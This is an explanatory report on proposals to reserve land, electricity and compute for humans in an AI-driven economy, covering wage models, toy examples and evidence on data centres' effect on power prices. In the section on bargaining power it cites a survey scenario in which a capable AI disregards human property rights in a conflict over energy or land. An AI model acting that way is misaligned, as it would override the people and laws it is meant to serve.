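# Reserving land, energy and computing power for humans in an economy run largely by AI

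## What would it mean to reserve resources for humans?

Resource reservation is a policy idea for an economy in which AI systems do most of the work. A government would keep some quantity or share of a scarce resource for people, however much the owners of AI systems would pay for it. The resource is usually land or electricity, sometimes water, and in some versions the computing power that AI runs on. The worry behind the idea is that if AI becomes productive enough, its owners may be able to outbid ordinary people for necessities while AI drives down what those people can earn.

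The economics writer Noah Smith stated the idea plainly in *Democratic economic policy in the age of AI*, a post in his newsletter Noahpinion on 20 February 2026. The post sketches a programme for the US Democratic Party that is meant to work however AI turns out. Part of the programme is "abundance", the movement to make housing, energy and food cheap by producing more of them. Smith worried that the extra supply might never reach people. Data centres, the buildings full of chips where AI runs, also need electricity, land and water, and he expected their owners to start outbidding farmers and housing developers for land, making food and homes more expensive.

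In the Noahpinion post, he proposed setting aside some land and other resources for growing food, for housing and for household electricity. He called this "human reservation" and suggested the slogan "reserve resources for humanity". He thought zoning and land-use rules could easily do this, though the result might be local and patchwork. He gave no quantities, named no agency to set them, and didn't discuss what happens if households come to need more than the reserve holds. One reader commented that reserving land was pointless because data centres occupy a tiny fraction of what is available, but that shielding households from higher electricity prices might make sense in some cases.

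### From an essay on jobs to a policy on land and power

The proposal grew out of an argument about work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) claimed that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every task. His reason was that compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, is finite at any given moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost.

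Smith's own example appears in the essay, which he reposted on Noahpinion in 2026. Suppose one unit of compute can do an hour of a doctor's work worth $1,000, while a human doctor produces only $200 of value in the same hour. Suppose the same unit of compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is at most $1,200, as long as the human doctor can't produce more than $200 of value doing something else in that hour. The human has a comparative advantage in seeing the patient because the human gives up less by doing it, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in the appointment.

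The protection depends on which resource is scarce. A shortage of computing power limits AI but not people, who need no chips to think, whereas both need energy. If the owners of AI could turn more energy directly into more computing power, Smith wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to get more AI. In 2024 he thought this unlikely, because governments would probably limit AI's use of resources or tax its owners, and because chips were hard to make for reasons that had little to do with energy. He pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have not changed much over time.

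Smith changed the essay's emphasis when he reposted it. His new introduction says that the real economic danger of AI is that it could take so much land and energy that too little remains for people, rather than that all jobs will disappear. He invited readers to see the essay as an argument for some limit on data centres, perhaps short of the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He also gave two examples of AI-specific constraints, a shortage of compute and a legal restriction on the energy and land that data centres may use. So on Smith's reasoning, a reserve would keep food and power affordable and also create by law the kind of scarcity that gives human work its value in the doctor example.

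Smith adjusted the proposal again in August 2026, in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. He argued that a decent life requires some minimum share of natural resources, which could be secured either by redistributing the income from AI so that people can afford what they need or by reserving enough natural resources for exclusively human use. He also dropped water from the list of contested resources, at least for now, because data centres recirculate most of their cooling water. Energy stayed on the list, and data centres already use more than 7% of US electricity.

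### Three things a government could reserve

The first candidates are physical resources, and Smith is the main proponent of reserving them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a related demand in *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*. It wants the US government to keep data centres and their supporting infrastructure off federal land and waters. This would withhold land from AI but would not set it aside for housing or farming, as a reserve in Smith's sense would.

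Others would set aside computing capacity. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, whose work Fortune (2026) reported, expects compute eventually to automate every task that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. He has suggested treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Universal basic compute would reserve resources more literally, by giving each person a share of the capacity itself to use, sell or give away.

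The third candidate is ownership of the assets that earn AI's income. The US labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, has been falling since about 2000. Smith noted another sharp drop in the third quarter of 2025, which he thought was too early and too sudden to be caused by AI. If the share keeps shrinking, people will need a claim on the rest of the income. In the February Noahpinion post, Smith proposed a national wealth fund that would buy a stake in the entire stock market and in large private companies such as OpenAI, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called for taxing capital rather than labour and using the money to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Giving everyone a holding of this sort is called universal basic capital.

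Giving people shares in companies reserves resources for them only loosely. Somebody with a reserved share of Nvidia has an income but, unlike somebody with a reserved share of a town's electricity, must still buy power at whatever price the data centres have bid it up to. If AI's owners spend heavily enough on energy, a dividend could rise every year and buy less power every year. This is an inference from Smith's argument that he doesn't draw himself, though it may be why he wanted both policies in the same programme.

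### How a reserve differs from a ban, a tax and a cash payment

A parking bay for disabled drivers is an everyday example of a reserved resource. It is kept for them however much another driver would pay to park there, and the rest of the car park works as usual.

The alternatives are easiest to compare in an invented town with 100 megawatts of power, where households need 30 and a data centre would buy all 100 at a price no household can match. A ban keeps the data centre out, and the other 70 megawatts go to less valuable uses or to none. New York did roughly this in July 2026, when it put a moratorium on building data centres, and Texas followed in August. A tax lets the data centre in and charges it extra. Virginia taxes the energy that data centres consume. *The dirty parts of the computing world, revisited* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) cites a press release in which the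 governor's office called this tax the first of its kind. But if the power is valuable enough to the data centre, it pays the tax and takes all 100 megawatts anyway, so the town collects revenue while households have no power. A cash payment, like the yearly dividend that the Alaska Permanent Fund sends to Alaska's residents, gives households more to bid with, but they keep their 30 megawatts only if the payments grow as fast as the data centre's bids. Under a reserve, those 30 megawatts are never for sale to the data centre, which competes with everyone else for the remaining 70.

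Reserving 30 megawatts out of 100 has the same effect as capping all other users at 70, until the town builds another power station. A reserve of a fixed quantity then leaves all the new power to the highest bidder, while a reserve of 30% grows with the supply. Smith wrote of reserving "some amount" and didn't specify a fixed quantity or a percentage. In a fast-growing economy, that choice could matter more than the initial size of the reserve.

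Noah Smith wrote in his August Noahpinion post that limiting the physical resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run. He opposed an immediate ban on construction because it would cut off the main source of US growth, and people would lose jobs and retirement savings. He also doubted that cash payments could win political support, since the Biden administration's expanded Child Tax Credit had struggled to do so and a universal income would cost far more. In his account, people would need less cash if basic goods were cheap, so a reserve and a modest payment could work together.

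### A living and a say

Proposals to reserve resources for people tend to conflate two aims. One is to ensure that people have enough food, housing and power to live on, whether or not anyone will pay for their labour. The other is to give people influence, so that companies and governments still have some reason to consider what they want.

Paid work has given people both income and bargaining power, which makes the two easy to confuse. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if no agreement were reached, and workers have it because they can stop working. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote that when AI complements people, they keep this power "in labor markets and in political decision-making". The paper also summarises an argument by the AI researcher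 Jan Kulveit and coauthors that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. If so, people would still lose bargaining power even if a government replaced every lost wage in full.

Bargaining theory helps show which aim a reserve serves. Each side in a negotiation has a disagreement point, which is what it is left with if talks fail. Guaranteed electricity improves a household's disagreement point, so a reserve that holds gives people a minimum to fall back on. It doesn't by itself give them leverage, meaning something that the owners of AI would miss. Smith's February case for reservation is almost entirely about the minimum. He presented the policy as an answer to the cost of living and to fear of AI, and didn't mention leverage.

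Ownership can bring influence because shares can carry votes, but in Smith's plan the government would hold the shares, so citizens would have only as much of that influence as they have over the state. One reader objected under the post that this would give politicians, who might be corrupt, a say in corporate affairs.

The floor and the influence may not stay separate for long, since somebody has to uphold the rule that creates the floor. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a 2026 survey of policies for a world in which AI can do every economically valuable task without human help, includes a scenario in which a human economy and a parallel AI economy come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights, which would make all redistribution policies irrelevant. The survey assumes that humanity avoids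 this scenario. Advocates of a reserve have to make a similar assumption or explain what would keep the rule in force.

### Jobs in late 2026

Proposals to reserve resources for humans respond to a forecast. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, on Noahpinion, Smith himself wrote that AI may replace all human jobs in the medium to long term but does not seem to be doing so yet.

US employment figures are mixed and mostly undramatic. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to its lowest rate since January 2025, as 178,000 people left the workforce. With immigration down and baby boomers retiring, some economists think the country needs close to zero net new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady. The AI investment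 boom has also lifted hiring in factories and construction.

Young people in jobs that AI can partly do are the main exception, and researchers disagree about them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study revised in August 2026, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had those occupations kept pace with the least exposed ones, according to Vibration's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Slower hiring explained most of the gap, and the researchers cautioned that they had found only a correlation. Germany's ifo Institute also found that full-time work among 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 14% since 2022, though total employment in the most exposed occupations rose 1.8%, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026).

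By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Statistics Canada's figures also weigh against AI as the cause of falling youth hiring. The hiring rate for young Canadians fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI could most easily take over (HeadTopics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

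Samuel Tombs, chief US economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, said before the November figures came out that he expects American job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. That would be a weak labour market, but very far from one in which people had to rely on Smith's reserve for food and housing.

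## Could AI price people out of land, energy and food?

Smith's argument from comparative advantage suggests, on its own, that people won't need a reserve. But the argument holds only while something limits AI without also limiting people. The economists and bloggers who have discussed it disagree mainly about whether such a limit will last and what wages would buy without it.

### What the human doctor can charge

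In Smith's doctor example, an hour of compute can earn $2,000 in engineering, so its owner won't rent it to a clinic for less. A patient who gains $1,000 from an AI appointment won't pay $2,000 for one, and instead sees a human doctor, whose appointment is worth only $200 but is affordable.

Economics textbooks illustrate the same point with a boss who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because his hours are limited and he can spend them on more valuable work. Compute limits AI as time limits the boss. Technologists often tell Smith that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. He replied in an update to the Noahpinion essay that more AI makes society richer, which increases spending on the best things AI can do and so raises the cost of using it for anything else. He expects human pay to rise too. If national income reached $10 million per person, he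 wrote, rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Comparative advantage determines who does which job in the example, but not the doctor's wage. Her pay could be anywhere between what she'd earn in her next best job and the $200 her patient gains. Whether that covers her rent and food depends on prices the example leaves out.

Smith's example limits the supply of compute. Suppose instead, in an invented extension of it, that AI's owners can add as many units of compute as they like for $500 an hour each, by buying more chips, land and power. They'll keep adding units as long as each one earns more than $500. Once they have filled the engineering jobs, they move on to patients, and competition pushes the price of an AI appointment down to about $500. The human doctor does a fifth as much good in an hour, so her hour sells for at most $100. If a unit of compute costs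 $50, her hour sells for at most $10. Smith's reply about rising opportunity costs no longer applies, because nobody has to give up any engineering for AI to see the patient.

### Restrepo's result, step by step

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages as compute keeps growing. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Matching a therapist's human touch, for example, might take a huge but finite amount. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute each earn what they add to output.

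He then splits work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is what the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, feeding people or advancing science. People also value supplementary work, but growth doesn't depend on it. His examples include hospitality, design and literature.

In the long run, compute takes on all the bottleneck work. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require AI to specialise and leave some essential jobs to people. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people grew all the food. Compute and the energy supply would keep growing but the number of farmers wouldn't, so food would become so scarce relative to everything else that it would be profitable to use compute for farming too. People could keep farming, but the cost of growing food with machines would set its price. Restrepo points out that David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century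 economist behind comparative advantage, never showed that both sides must specialise. In the textbook case of two countries and two goods, a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

Once compute can do all the essential work, an hour of labour is worth whatever compute it saves. If every task is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, Restrepo's formula for total output comes down to this:

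output = A × (Q + C × H)

Q is total compute, H is total human labour, C is the compute needed to do one person's work, and A is the output per unit of compute. In the long run of Restrepo's model, compute and labour are added together, so more machines don't make each worker more productive. They do in a standard model of today's economy, where compute and labour are multiplied.

A worker earns A × C, the amount one more worker adds to output, where C is the compute needed to do the worker's job and A is the output each unit of compute adds. In a hypothetical example, if an hour of nursing takes three units of compute and each unit adds $20 to output, a nurse earns $60 an hour. If the number of data centres doubles, the economy may nearly double in size, but the nurse still earns $60. Workers earn the most by moving to whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replicate. People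 in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than A × C, because at a higher wage automating their work would be profitable too.

Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers had a peak capacity of about 10²¹ in 2023. On those figures, eight billion brains had more than 10,000 times the capacity of all computers, so the economy was still far from this limit. He also cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible by comparison.

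Still, Restrepo proves that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they did before AGI. The proof involves a kind of reserve, a zone without AGI where a small cross-section of the workforce works exactly as people did before. If these workers moved there, they would produce output worth what such workers used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth what they earn with AGI. If markets already use everyone efficiently, the move can't raise total output, so they must earn at least as much with AGI as they did before it.

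The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, the people in the zone have to compete with AI's owners for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof's logic then fails. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that wages and the returns to land, combined, would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of society as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would get only the wages and would have to pay the higher rent.

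A reserve looks a lot like an attempt to build Restrepo's zone, though he doesn't propose one himself. To go on producing what they did before, people in the zone would need land and energy that AI's owners can't buy. Matching their old wages would take all the land and energy they used to work with, whereas a reserve of farmland would secure only their food.

### Why a fixed supply of land lowers wages

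Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes land in its model. The model divides work into many small tasks, which machines take over in order of difficulty. As long as plenty of tasks still need people, labour is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. When too few such tasks are left, some people move back into tasks that machines can also do, and from then on a unit of labour earns exactly as much as a unit of capital.

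Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. By the time machines can do about 91% of tasks, workers no longer earn a premium over machines.

AI needn't price people out if automation is slow. Korinek and Suh show that when machines take over a small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, people can save and invest fast enough to keep labour scarce, and wages grow forever. This changes if every new machine also needs some land, minerals or sunlight, because the supply of these doesn't grow and each extra machine adds less than the last. Investors stop building when a machine no longer earns enough to cover its wear and compensate them for waiting. Automation continues after that, and labour eventually stops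 being scarce no matter how many hard tasks remain. In their simulation, where these fixed resources receive just 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after about 25. Without this constraint, wages would have kept rising. Landowners do better, since their rent grows in line with output.

The model is of limited use for judging whether people could afford food. It has only one good, so food can't become more expensive relative to other goods. It also has one household that owns all the land and capital, so there are no landless tenants.

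Korinek and Suh also find ways wages could rise. If AI speeds up research as well as production, wages recover and keep growing. They expect fixed factors to slow research eventually too, but they don't model the two effects together. Society could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, or a government could slow automation to the pace that raises wages fastest. In their simulation, slowing automation this way reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced. A cap on AI strict enough to keep wages growing could therefore greatly reduce output, which may be a reason to prefer a reserve that only secures necessities.

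### An invented acre

A toy example with made-up numbers shows how food could become unaffordable in an economy that is getting richer. An acre of land can grow 100 bushels of grain a year, or it can hold part of a data centre that earns $10,000 a year after other costs. Demand for AI work is high enough to fill every acre that landowners choose to convert. A landowner will grow grain only if it also brings in $10,000, so grain costs at least $100 a bushel. A worker who earns $1,000 a year and spends all of it on grain can buy at most 10 of the 20 bushels she needs.

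The $1,000 wage can be derived from Restrepo's reasoning. It is what the worker would earn if a tenth of an acre of data centre could do her year's work. She needs a fifth of an acre of farmland to live on, so she can't afford enough food, because the machine needs less land to do her job than she needs to stay alive. A richer economy doesn't help. If the data centre earned $20,000 an acre instead of $10,000, her wage would double to $2,000, but grain would also double to $200 a bushel, and she could still buy only 10 bushels.

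Now suppose the government reserves 0.3 acre per person for growing food, enough for 30 bushels each, and only people may buy what it grows. The data centre's earnings no longer affect the price, because nobody may put a data centre on that land. Sellers have 30 bushels for every $1,000 that people can spend, so the price settles at about $33 a bushel, and the worker ends up with 10 bushels more than she needs. The landowner bears the cost, earning about $1,000 from each 0.3 acre instead of the $3,000 a data centre would have brought.

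The example leaves out a great deal:

- The worker buys nothing but grain. Housing and electricity would need reserves of their own, or she would need money left over.
- AI might raise farm yields. At 300 bushels an acre, grain would cost about $33 with no reserve at all.
- The worker owns no land. If she owned a fifth of an acre, she could lease it to the data centre for $2,000 and buy her 20 bushels.
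- The town can't import grain from places where nobody wants to build data centres.
- Nobody resells the reserved food, and nobody offers her cash instead, although $1,000 a year would buy the 10 missing bushels at the current price.
- Demand for AI work never runs out, however many acres landowners convert.

The last of these contributes most to the result. Data centres now occupy very little land, and as long as that is true, farmers and housebuilders set the price of most acres.

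Markets have moved necessities away from poor people before, without any AI. In the 2024 essay, Smith cited the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He also cited India in the late 1800s, where growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, people far away could pay more for the resource than local people could.

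### The cost of keeping a horse

Horses are the usual precedent for the worker in the toy example. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it didn't protect them. Smith himself raised this as the most frightening objection to his argument.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* extends the comparison, noting that for a long time new technology made more work for horses. A horse towing a canal barge could pull 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, largely because goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations. But the internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly everything that horses did, and by 1960 the US horse population had fallen by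 85%.

The essay uses an example to explain why comparative advantage didn't help horses. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough. Its acre a day frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer is better off without the horse.

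The worker who can buy 10 bushels and needs 20 is in the same position. But the history of horses doesn't fit the fear about food well. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, so horses were losing their jobs while their feed was getting cheaper. Answering a reader, the essay's author guessed that the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, mattered more because tractors did nothing to reduce them. Smith similarly blamed the cost of urban land for stables and of the time people spent looking after the animals. If people followed the same pattern, AI could make food cheap and still leave them unable to afford somewhere to live, and a reserve that covered only farmland would not protect the land they needed for housing.

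Horses also depended entirely on their owners' goodwill, and many farmers did keep their old horses after buying machines. In 1940, federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms. People, by contrast, can vote and own property, which is why Smith thinks governments would step in long before anyone starved.

### Why labour might keep its value

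More generally, the horse objection is that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not a living. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 reply to an essay by David Oks, accepts that some human labour will stay valuable but argues that this doesn't settle how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who gets the gains. One reader answered that the goods people want would probably become cheaper too, so what matters is whether wages or prices fall faster. Another replied that at some point AI's owners would gain more from turning the land people use into AI infrastructure than the conversion would cost them. The toy example shows that both could be right, since grain gets cheaper if AI raises yields and more expensive if AI raises the value of the land.

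In *What About The Horses?*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why he thinks people will avoid the fate of horses, which engines replaced. First, engines beat horses by roughly the same margin at everything, whereas an AI might do the work of a thousand software engineers but only two economists. When the margins differ, more AI lets people and AI specialise, which raises each person's output. Second, people can use new technology, whereas horses couldn't drive tractors. Third, people own the AI, so they'll spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make. He gives the example of Google, which saved everyone a lot of research time, and says people spent the gains on restaurants and health care.

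Tabarrok's point about uneven margins doesn't by itself get around Restrepo's wage cap. In Restrepo's model, too, the compute needed to match a person differs from task to task. The cap still appears because some finite amount of compute can do every essential task and the supply of compute keeps growing. To get around it, Tabarrok would need AI to remain unable to do some essential work, or spending on human-made things to grow fast enough to compensate. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht agrees that if AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, any cost advantage leads to AI doing everything. But he thinks this conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that AI will eventually be a perfect substitute.

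Tabarrok says his argument would fail if AI made the things people produce so abundant that their prices fell faster than people's output rose. It would also fail if robots improved a lot while AI's general intelligence stalled, so that machines replaced workers without making society much richer. He says less about land. His reasons are mostly about how much people can earn, but in the toy example the worker is safe only if her wage grows faster than the data centre's bid for her acre. If she earned $2,000 while the data centre still earned $10,000, she could buy her 20 bushels without any reserve, but if both amounts doubled, she'd be no better off.

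### Could chips hold AI back?

Smith argues that the difficulty of making chips could prevent the horse scenario. If chips stay scarce, AI's owners won't have enough of them to use up all the land and power.

The blogger Steve Newman raised several objections to the essay soon after it appeared, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. People often do worse work than AI would with the same materials. Nobody would have a person drive a delivery van if AI drove more safely, because the van and its cargo are valuable too. Finding and briefing a person could also take longer than having an AI do the job, and the jobs left might change faster than people could retrain. The objection about materials applies to Smith's doctor. Suppose her appointment needs a consulting room, and AI doctors have pushed the rent up to $250 an hour. The $200 of value she provides wouldn't cover the room,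 even if she worked for nothing.

Newman also thought that Smith had changed the argument without saying so. When Smith wrote that governments wouldn't let people starve so that AI could have their energy, he was relying on politics rather than comparative advantage.

The two of them then debated this by email in March 2024, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth wouldn't put everything into building more chip factories. Such a ruler could turn farmland into solar farms and use the materials for houses to build robots. Chips limit AI in the short run, but Newman argued that the best long-run investment would be to remove that limit. He didn't see how Rock's Law, the rising cost of new chip factories, would prevent this, because the world could keep building factories of the previous generation. Smith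 agreed on that point. He was unsure whether it would make sense to keep investing until energy could readily be turned into compute, and wrote "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations".

He was more confident about the remedy. If people wanted to stop AI from crowding them out, they would only need to limit the energy that goes to data centres, rather than make many different rules. He also liked the idea of nationalising all natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public, which he thought would be easier than collectivising AI itself.

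By the end, Smith and Newman had agreed on a summary that Newman drafted. People will have plenty of work if a natural limit holds AI back, or if a legal one does, such as a cap on data centres' energy. Sharing out wealth would also protect people, though they might then neither have jobs nor need them. If none of these happened, a large part of the population could become very poor. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. They still disagreed about the natural limit. Smith had thought it might be enough by itself, but Newman didn't expect a serious one to arise.

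Korinek and Suh support Newman about the long run and Smith about the transition. They treat chips and chip factories as reproducible, and only resources such as land, minerals and energy as truly fixed. When a breakthrough suddenly lets machines do many new tasks, there isn't enough compute to do them all, so people keep doing those tasks and compute earns very high returns. The high returns attract investment, and wages fall as the new compute arrives. Once people have left those tasks altogether, wages begin to rise again, and eventually compute earns no more than any other kind of capital. They say this adjustment may last a long time but don't estimate how long.

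Restrepo reaches a compatible result for the transition. If compute limits automation, machines take over work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and software is the limit, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's wages. A shortage of chips therefore protects workers during the transition, but it also limits how much AI everyone can have.

The sides disagree, then, about how easily land and energy can be turned into AI work. In the invented example of the acre, suppose the world's factories make only enough chips to fill one acre in a hundred. The data centre's builders can choose among a hundred landowners, so they needn't pay much more than a farmer would. Grain might cost $5 a bushel, and the worker's $1,000 would buy 200 bushels. The profits from AI would go to whoever made the chips. If chip factories could grow as fast as builders found land and power,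 the builders would run out of acres before they ran out of chips, landowners would collect the profits, and grain would go back to $100. The economy could also move from the first case to the second, with chips limiting AI for a decade or two and land or power limiting it afterwards. A reserve would do little for food prices in the first period and would matter most in the second.

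## Are data centres crowding out households, and how could a share be protected?

Data centres aren't leaving households short of anything yet. Americans can still buy all the electricity they want, and data centres cover a very small share of the country's land. Any harm so far would show up in prices, because a large new buyer can make power more expensive for everyone on the same grid. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened, and the evidence so far is more favourable to data centres than the forecasts are.

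### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. One terawatt-hour would supply roughly 95,000 American homes for a year. The IEA estimates that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but their share is nearer 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours of world consumption given in its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The share should reach about 3% by 2030.

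The American share is larger. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. They expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, though the share could be anywhere from 9.5% to 15.3%. If the share rose steadily between those years, it would be about 7% in 2026, close to Noah Smith's figure. Their forecast is based on the chips that companies are likely to install and doesn't model power shortages, so data centres would use less than forecast if the grid couldn't supply them.

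Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab calculate that demand from all other electricity users will also grow, by 24% between 2024 and 2030, so data centres would account for a third of the total increase. The IEA expects their share of US growth to be closer to half.

National averages hide most of the pressure that data centres put on electricity supplies in particular states. *Powering Intelligence*, a study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), found that data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in only one state, Virginia. It projects that their share there will reach 39% to 57% by 2030. In its middle scenario, seven more states pass 20% by then, including Oregon, Iowa and Arizona. If any American government needed to reserve power for homes soon, it would probably be the government of one of these states.

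### What data centres have done to bills

The best evidence about recent years suggests that data centres have not raised electricity prices, although more than two-thirds of Americans polled by YouGov in 2025 expected prices to rise if one came to their area (Fortune, 2026).

Suppose, for example, that a grid has $100 million a year of fixed costs for power stations, poles and wires, and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours a year. The fixed cost is therefore 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the grid has enough spare capacity, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for everyone. If the data centre needs $50 million a year of new lines and power stations, and all customers share that cost, it rises to 12 cents.

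Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that the net effect of each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity was to lower household electricity prices by about 0.4%. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew 160% between 2019 and 2024, which implies a price about 6% lower than without that growth. Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make a direct comparison of states misleading. The researchers therefore predicted where data centres went from the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, reasoning that such an old plan can't have responded to modern electricity prices.

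The 6% estimate is quite uncertain. The method works only if, among states with similar populations and economies, highway plans affect electricity prices only through data centres. Spread-out states with a lot of highway may differ in other ways, such as how much power line they need per customer. The statistical link between highways and data centres is also fairly weak, though the researchers' test allows for that. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, which power companies largely fund.

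The direction is more credible because other work agrees with it. Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025) quotes a press report on research by Ryan Hledik of the consultancy Brattle and others. They found that states with spikes in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 had lower prices overall, and that poles and wires did most to raise rates. In North Dakota, demand rose almost 40%, partly because of data centres, while inflation-adjusted prices fell. Virginia's prices rose about as fast as the national average. A study by the consultancy E3 for Virginia's legislature found no evidence that data centres had shifted their costs onto households there.

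Forecasts are worse because they involve far more capacity. American data centres added 21.3 gigawatts in the ten years to 2024, according to Watten and colleagues' data. Texas alone has 371 announced projects that would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, on a grid whose record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled those projects and found that they would raise the price Texas households pay in the summer season by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The estimate depends heavily on the weather, and ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents when conditions from different years are used.

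Goldman Sachs also projected that building AI infrastructure would raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028, Fortune reported. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and these payments have already jumped. E3 attributes about half of the recent rise to growing demand. The rest came from changes to market rules, power station closures and other factors.

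These findings are more compatible than they seem. The IEA expects new demand to lower prices where a grid has spare capacity and raise them where supply is tight, and Watten and colleagues warn that limits on building could reverse their result. The disagreement is about how fast power companies can build. If they keep up with demand, households may never need electricity reserved for them, but if they don't, the past decade is a poor guide to future prices.

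### Testing the claim about farmland

Noah Smith predicted that AI companies would outbid farmers for land and turn farms into data centres and power plants, driving up food prices. The outbidding is plausible. SpaceX plans a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*), and a company spending that much could easily outbid a farmer. The rise in food prices is more doubtful because it depends on how much farmland the companies want.

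A rough calculation suggests that data centres' use of land crowds out very few households. In Aurora, Colorado, a developer proposed a 500-megawatt data centre on 108 acres, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026). Berkeley Lab's Smith and colleagues expect US data centres to need 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030. At the Aurora project's density, all of them would fit on about 32,000 acres. A reader commenting on Noahpinion put the land that grows corn for ethanol fuel at 30 million acres, over 900 times as much. Other campuses may use more land per megawatt than the two-storey building in Aurora, but even at ten times as much, the total would be about 1% of the ethanol land.

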